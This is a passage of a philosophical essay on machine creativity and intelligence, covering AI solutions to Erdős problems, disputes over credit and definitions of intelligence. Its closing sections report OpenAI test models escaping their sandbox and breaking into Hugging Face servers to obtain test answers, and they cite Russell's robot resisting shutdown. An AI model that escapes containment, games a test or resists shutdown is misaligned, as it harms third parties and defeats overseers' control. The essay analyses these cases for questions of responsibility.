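Boden also distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a good metaphor does. Exploratory creativity finds something that nobody had noticed within an accepted style or set of rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can have ideas that were previously impossible. For example, when nineteenth-century mathematicians gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, they could describe spaces in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees.

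None of these definitions includes free will or consciousness, so a machine could meet them. For Boden, whether a computer could "really" be creative was a further question that its performance alone would not answer.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci wanted a stricter standard. In 2001 they proposed the Lovelace test, which a machine passes if it meets three conditions:

- It produces some output, such as a story.
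- The output is not a fluke, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it.
- The machine's designers, or anyone with their knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output from its design, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci built a program called Brutus that wrote short stories about betrayal. Some were quite good, but Brutus fails the test because its designers knew exactly how it wrote them.

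The third condition depends on what counts as an explanation. The developers of a language model can record every multiplication that led to a sentence. If that is an explanation, every program fails, however brilliant its output. If they also have to say why the model produced one idea rather than another, they usually cannot, and then almost every large model passes, including one that writes a dull poem. A model that passed could also fail later with the same output, because researchers had got better at looking inside models. Most people would not call Mozart less creative if a neuroscientist explained how he wrote his operas.

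The philosophers Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes hold that a creative product must come from an agent who is responsible for it. Snowflakes are often new and beautiful, but nobody calls them creative, because no agent made them. This condition seems sensible. Whether a computer can be creative then depends on whether it can be an agent, and so on which account of agency one accepts. On List's account, some machines are already agents. If agency requires libertarian free will, no machine is an agent, but then the objection that machines are not original is just the objection that they have no free will.

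### Sixty-eight open problems

To know whether a machine can produce something new, we have to rule out that it is repeating something old, and it is easy to get this wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, explained that he had marked them as open only because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, which was useful, but Samuel's remark was literally true in this case.

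A year later Bloom helped to design a better test. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that companies announce their successes but rarely say how many problems their models failed to solve, how much they spent, or how much people guided the search. For their test, Bloom chose in advance 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He picked only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

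Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help. It could not use the internet, but it had an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. The five solutions together cost over $220,000 in computing. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed.

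One of the first two solutions contradicted what Erdős and two colleagues had expected when they posed the problem. The problem concerns an infinite network of points in which some pairs are joined. Suppose that every finite part of the network is almost two-colourable, meaning that once a few joins are removed, two colours are enough to give joined points different colours. Erdős and his colleagues suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of removals grew with the size of the part. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the number grows slowly enough. It solved the problem in all six attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the solutions contain three different arguments.

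The scores may understate the models' ability, because a model might find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. An earlier OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in 18 pages. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the 18-page version could cite.

In another respect, the scores could overstate the models' originality. A problem can stay open for decades and then be solved by a small change to a known method, so a solution does not guarantee a significant new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom say that experts will need time to judge how new these arguments are. Astra may therefore not have done anything transformational in Boden's sense, though there is little doubt that the results are new.

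By 29 October 2026, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's regularly updated page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of results that month.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release on 6 October was much larger than Epoch's test and much harder to judge. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, each using about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. The number of groups is about 9% of the number of problems, but this is not a success rate, because one group can contain several results and OpenAI chose which to publish.

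The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others and that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

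The logic in that 42% is very probably sound. Checking the rest depends on a small number of human readers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Another mathematician described some of the texts as AI garbage.

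A Lean check shows only that a formal statement follows from the axioms. It doesn't show that the statement is the one mathematicians cared about, that nobody had proved it before, or that the written paper gives the same argument. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers found some results in the collection that others had already obtained.

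Two of OpenAI's most famous claims show the other gaps. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen and colleagues, who found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the models may have found two different proofs.

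In October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another prize problem, the existence of the Yang–Mills theory that underlies particle physics. The physicists in charge of the proof later released its Lean code. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes unless further results accompany it. If so, the proof may be valid but does not establish what OpenAI claimed.

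The model may also have come up with some of the questions itself. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suggested this because some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked, and the suggestion remains a guess. If it is right, the model can also find questions, which many mathematicians consider harder than answering them.

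### Disputes over credit

Mathematicians give credit to whoever publishes first, a practical rule that works less well when a machine finds the proof. Bañuelos (2026) describes such a case in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*. GPT-6 Astra found the first proof of a conjecture on 27 September, and Constantin Kogler, a young researcher in Princeton, spent ten days with a colleague understanding and rewriting it. Kogler posted his own paper four hours after seeing that OpenAI had published a proof, and he says that his paper is much better. He may deserve credit for making the proof intelligible, but neither he nor anyone at OpenAI seems to have found it.

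In the dispute over Navier–Stokes, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denies it. If they are right, some of what the model produced had been put into it a few weeks or months earlier, and much of the credit belongs to them. Records of what the model had access to could settle this dispute, but no record could show whether a machine originates things in Amigo's sense.

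A similar dispute arose in biology. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic credited its model Claude with helping to discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. "Helping" may well be accurate, but it could mean anything from finding the decisive step to tidying up someone else's work.

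### Where the output is weaker

Mathematics suits machines because a checker can verify when they have succeeded. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on work without such a checker, giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers from a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result. There were only two cases, and both models are older than Astra, but the result suggests that judging what is worth reporting was still harder for these systems than carrying out the work.

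Different language models also tend to produce the same ideas. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a related effect on people in 2024. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Judges rated stories about 8% higher for novelty when the writer could get up to five ideas from the model, but the stories written with its help were more alike than the rest.

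This is a weakness, and it fits the view that a language model returns a blend of what people have written. But it describes what models do when the request is general and nothing rules out the obvious answer. People also compare time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it. An open conjecture rules out the obvious answer, because mathematicians have usually tried it already.

### Who contributed what

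Astra's disproof of the first problem on Bloom's list is probably the best case for looking at contributions one by one. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, as does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest member N of a set of n numbers can be. He conjectured in 1931, when he was 18, that N can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ:

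N ≥ c · 2ⁿ

The best earlier construction brought N down to about 0.22 · 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no fixed fraction of 2ⁿ is a lower bound for N, because for any fraction, however small, some set has an N below that fraction of 2ⁿ. Its first disproof cost $405, too much to count towards its benchmark score. The table compares that disproof with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

| | Erdős's first problem | Fermat's Last Theorem |
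|---|---|---|
| People | Erdős asked the question, Bloom selected it, and OpenAI built and trained the model. | Fermat stated the theorem, Ken Ribet linked it to a modern conjecture in 1986, and Wiles decided to work on it. |
| Data | The model had its training text and the offline collection of papers. | Wiles had his education and several centuries of published number theory. |
| Search | The model worked for 27 hours without human guidance. | Wiles worked for about seven years, mostly alone, and Richard Taylor helped him repair a gap. |
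| Checking | Software checked every step in Lean. | Referees found the gap in 1993 and later approved the repaired proof. |

In both cases other people supplied the question and most of the tools. If that means the model did not originate its disproof, then Wiles did not originate his proof either. The search produced the missing step, and no person took part in the search in the first column.

Some differences favour Wiles. He chose his problem, having wanted to solve it since he was a boy, while Astra worked on what it was given. The choice can matter a great deal. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi writes that often the only barrier to a result is asking the right question, and quotes a report that two other models proved one of Astra's results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Wiles could also explain his proof to other mathematicians,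 whereas Bloom had to work out for himself what Astra's argument was about. Bloom found it more natural to restate the argument in terms of lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

So Wiles did more of the things that deserve credit. But all these differences are matters of degree, and engineers could reduce them, for instance by training a model to choose its own problems or write better explanations.

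### Amigo's Einstein test

Amigo would not change his mind if a machine did all of this, or even if it derived relativity or solved quantum gravity, the case he calls the "Einstein test". He says that would only show what computation can do with enough data and search. He also proposes a "who decided?" test, in which he traces every decision a machine appears to make back to its designers, deployers and users.

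It is hard to see what could refute the claim on these terms. No discovery by a machine counts, however great. Amigo credits a machine's self-chosen goals to the people who asked for them, and random novelty to the noise. An experiment showing that people have no libertarian free will would remove the contrast with people, but it would not refute his claim about machines, and nobody knows how to do such an experiment.

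A claim that no observation could refute may still be true. "No bachelor is married" is true because of what the word "bachelor" means, so no survey of bachelors could refute it. If "machines originate nothing" is true in the same way, it is true because of how Amigo uses the word "originate", and it gives no reason to expect that a machine will fail at quantum gravity.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a test, also based on Einstein, that a machine could pass or fail. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in about 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it did, the theory could not simply have been copied from the training data. Failure would support the view that machines only recombine what they are given, though it might also mean that there was too little text from before 1911 to train a good model.

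Lovelace took a similar risk when she said that the Analytical Engine could do only what people know how to order it to perform, and could not anticipate mathematical truths. She was right about that machine. Her claim is hard to extend to all machines after Astra's disproof of Erdős's conjecture, since nobody knew how to disprove it and most people who had worked on it were trying to prove it.

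## Intelligence: what the denial amounts to

Amigo thinks no machine will ever be intelligent in the human sense, even if one works out a theory of quantum gravity. Many AI researchers would call such a machine extremely intelligent, but they may mean something different by "intelligent".

### Success, learning and free choice

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) looked for what ten definitions of human intelligence have in common. They concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent is whatever chooses the actions. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or a whole world, and it sends the agent observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the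 best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. If the coin game lasts 100 rounds and each correct guess earns 0.01, a player who always guesses "one" has a V of 0.5, and one who guesses at random has a V of about 0.33. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. This is the same K that Amigo uses, but here it measures the task and not the agent's output. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

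Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Agents that reason this way score higher under these weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights could change which of two agents scores higher. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K.

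The definition doesn't restrict what happens inside the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons. Legg and Hutter say that understanding, consciousness and free will matter only if they measurably affect performance. They would count even an enormous table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it did well in enough environments. Most people would hesitate to call such a table intelligent, so the definition departs from ordinary usage too.

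But it isn't biased against Amigo. Legg and Hutter knew of no upper limit on Υ for feasible machines, but they point out that if someone proved one and people scored above it, this would show that something in people is beyond computation.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than by how well it performs. His definition takes into account what the system already knew, how much it practised and how far the new tasks differ from the old. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learner needed. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself to master chess. By this standard, a child who plays decently after fifty games may be more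 intelligent than AlphaZero, despite being much worse at chess.

So one can deny that a machine is intelligent without mentioning free will or consciousness, and a better machine could change the verdict. The same is true under a definition that Landgrebe and Smith take from the philosopher Max Scheler, which says that a living thing behaves intelligently when it suddenly does the right thing in a new situation, without trial and error. Most experimental science would fail that test because it consists largely of trial and error.

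Chollet's definition has critics as well. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the word means only that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition does not consider whether a system sets its own goals, and warns that tests based on it may measure only ability at one type of puzzle. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a biological version, which multiplies the learner's efficiency by how well it keeps itself alive. A bacterium could then count as more of an agent than a much more skilful machine whose tasks and goals come from outside.

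Amigo's definition of intelligence, the capacity to choose well for reasons and ends, resembles the Thomist account of intellect and will. The intellect grasps what is true, and the will accepts or rejects it. Mallett gives the example of Pythagoras's theorem, which a person can understand as true of every right triangle and still refuse to believe. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, draws on the same tradition but gives Amigo only partial support. It follows Aquinas in describing two sides of intelligence, a direct grasp of the truth and step-by-step reasoning. It counts willing and choosing among the powers of a rational being, along with loving, desiring and the life of the body. An article in Public Discourse says that for Aquinas the core of intelligence is understanding. We meet particular horses, but we understand what it is to be a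 horse. A Thomist could therefore think that Amigo is wrong to define intelligence by choice rather than understanding.

### Whether the dispute is only verbal

Amigo says the answer depends on how intelligence is defined. If it is "fast, adaptive computation", he writes, calculators already beat us at arithmetic, other systems beat us at search and at finding patterns in large amounts of data, and sufficiently powerful machines can reach AGI. He says machines cannot reach it if intelligence includes choosing for a purpose. He doesn't discuss Legg and Hutter, but a machine that adapted quickly to many kinds of task would score well on their measure, and he can accept that it is intelligent in their sense while denying that it is in his own.

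Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, discusses how to recognise an argument that is only about words. He begins with William James's story of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to the opposite side. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. Once people agree on this, they can only argue about what "go round" means. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means.

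To test for this, he suggests banning the expression. If the parties can find another sentence that they still disagree about, and settling it would at least partly settle the original argument, then the dispute was about more than words. If they can't find one, it was probably verbal. Without the word "intelligent", at least four disagreements remain:

- whether machines will ever be able to do all the intellectual work that people do
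- whether people make choices that are neither determined by the past nor a matter of chance
- whether machines experience anything
- whether people alone should answer for what machines do.

Landgrebe and Smith answer no to the first question, and a machine could prove them wrong. Amigo's argument depends on a yes to the second, which isn't about machines. Faggin answers no to the third for ordinary computers, but there is no agreed way to check this.

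The claim that intelligence requires free choice is not on the list. Amigo could agree with Legg and Hutter about everything a machine does and about whether it chooses freely, and still disagree with them about whether to call it intelligent. That part of their dispute is verbal. Chalmers stresses that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and real between another. When Landgrebe and Smith say that machines are not intelligent, they also expect the machines to fail at something.

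A Thomist could object that intelligence has a nature, which a definition can get right or wrong. There was a similar dispute about whales. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, although he knows it has lungs and warm blood. As Chalmers points out, Ishmael need only disagree with the biologists about the word. But the biologists had a good reason for their usage, because calling a whale a mammal helps to predict its internal anatomy. Amigo's definition would have a similar advantage if only free choosers could make great discoveries. He gives up that advantage when he allows that "spectacular computation" could produce the same outputs.

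### Why the word might matter

Even a verbal dispute can have serious consequences. Chalmers mentions arguments about what counts as marriage, murder or torture, where the answer can change someone's life. Defenders of the argument against machine intelligence can say the same about the word "intelligent". People tend to defer to whatever they consider intelligent, and they may trust it or feel they owe it something. If a hospital tells a patient that an intelligent system has examined her scan, she may assume that someone has thought about her case.

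The Vatican quotes Pope Francis's remark that using the word "intelligence" for AI can be misleading, and says AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. It objects to language that blurs the line between tools and persons, partly because children who get used to chatbots may start to see teachers as mere dispensers of information. Mallett would rename the technology "artificial estimation", after the power that lets animals respond to their surroundings without reasoning. A traditional example is a sheep that runs from a wolf without any concept of danger. The name suits a spam filter fairly well but is a poor fit for Astra's disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

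These are good reasons to be careful with the word, but they don't show what machines can do. Trust should depend on how reliable a system is at a particular task. Accountants trust calculators without thinking of them as intelligent. Moral standing is also a separate matter, and the Vatican's own view of it weakens the case for denying machines the word. It holds that a person's dignity doesn't depend on skills or achievements, so an unconscious patient has as much of it as anyone else. If so, a machine that solves problems wouldn't gain dignity or take any away from people.

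Denying that machines are intelligent can also mislead people into thinking that the machines are not very capable. Mondaq's *OpenAI And "Escaping" Models*, a legal commentary on an incident in July 2026, denies that the AI models involved exercised any human intelligence. It also says they solved the puzzle "really well" and calls some of what they did "clever".

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had deliberately relaxed some of the safeguards that normally prevent such attacks, but meant to keep the models inside a closed test environment. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.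 The intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and login credentials. Five days later OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models. It said it had neither instructed nor foreseen what they did, and had learned of it only after Hugging Face's disclosure.

OpenAI's early explanation was that the models had become fixated on doing well in the test and had worked out that Hugging Face probably held the solutions. On 26 August, OpenAI published an official report on the failures that had led to the breach. Washenko (2026) covered the report for Engadget in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*.

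### Who is responsible

Amigo writes that "responsibility remains human because purpose remains human". In this case, his question "who decided?" leads to the people at OpenAI who set the test, relaxed the safeguards and approved the test environment. Any inquiry should begin with them, but as far as the published accounts show, none of them decided to break into Hugging Face.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", where nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does. We normally blame people for a machine's actions only if they could have foreseen and controlled them. The makers of a learning machine may be unable to do either, and it makes little sense to blame the machine.

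The gap may be smaller than it looks. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it crashes, but we can blame him for setting out tired. OpenAI likewise controlled whether to run the test and what precautions to take. It could be at fault without having foreseen this particular break-in, if it should have foreseen that something like it could happen. The closed environment suggests it had at least considered the general risk. If its precautions were reasonable, though, some of the gap remains.

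The law has a similar gap. Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, writes that if an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired, trained and instructed the employee with care. This rule doesn't apply to an AI system, which is neither an employee nor a legal person. American computer fraud law requires intent, and English law on computer misuse refers to a "person". That leaves negligence, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* suggests that relaxing the safeguards in an inadequate test environment begins to look negligent. Weil is less sure, because nobody has established what reasonable care means for such systems and the developer holds most of the evidence.

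Weil proposes treating AI companies like the keepers of wild animals. If a tiger escapes and mauls someone, its keeper has to pay damages, however good the cage was. Nobody has to show that the keeper decided on the attack, or that the tiger had free will. Under a similar rule for AI, people would have to answer for what machines do, as Amigo concludes they must, but the rule wouldn't depend on his claim that people made every decision. It would determine who pays for the harm, but not who deserves blame for it.

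The Vatican is more careful than Amigo. It also holds that only human beings are moral agents, but it admits that responsibility is difficult to determine when nobody can follow how a system reached its result. It therefore asks for someone to be accountable at every stage of an AI system's use, so that responsibility is clear beforehand.

Several legal and political disputes now depend on this. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that a public interest law group has sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who talk about "rogue" agents instead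 of management's decisions risk helping the company defend itself. They have a point, but the agents' behaviour still matters, because investigators can't judge the precautions without knowing what those precautions had to prevent.

### Whether a machine without a will is dangerous

The philosopher Jonathan Simon had suggested that even if there are limits to what computation can achieve, machines might still be better than people at gaining power. Landgrebe and Smith replied that seeking power requires a will, which chimpanzees have and computers will never have. This is one of their reasons for thinking that machines will not rule the world, alongside their argument that nobody can model the brain.

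The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already rejected a similar idea in 2019. Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, quotes his remark about films in which machines become conscious and start to hate people: "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters". In one of Russell's examples, someone tells a robot to fetch coffee. The robot can't do this if somebody switches it off, so a sufficiently capable robot has a reason to prevent that, even if it has no feelings about it. The robot is dangerous because it has a goal and is good at finding ways to achieve it.

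Russell was talking about consciousness and Landgrebe and Smith are talking about a will, but the problem is similar. If having a will means only pursuing a goal and overcoming obstacles to it, OpenAI's agents seem to have had one. If it means more than that, the agents broke into another company's servers without one, so lacking a will in that sense did not make them safe.

Landgrebe and Smith could rightly reply that this is a long way from ruling the world. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion within days, and the published accounts describe agents focused on a test, not on gaining power for its own sake. The incident shows that machines can cause harm that nobody intended, though not that they could take control of a society or would try to. Amigo, unlike Landgrebe and Smith, recognizes this danger. He warns that if people specify a machine's purposes badly, the results will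 predictably be bad, which is much the same danger that Wiener saw in his war-game machine.

The incident is also evidence about ability. The agents found a previously unknown flaw and got past obstacles that OpenAI had expected to hold. This counts against the view that such systems can only repeat what their makers have planned for them. It is weaker evidence about their general abilities, since they had plenty of training in working with computers and software.

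The records of the attack are almost no evidence about whether the agents had libertarian free will or experience, because the agents could have done exactly the same things with or without either. Someone who accepts List's conditions for free will could still use the records as evidence that the agents had goals and acted on them. Weil notes that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack and still couldn't tell which model was behind it.
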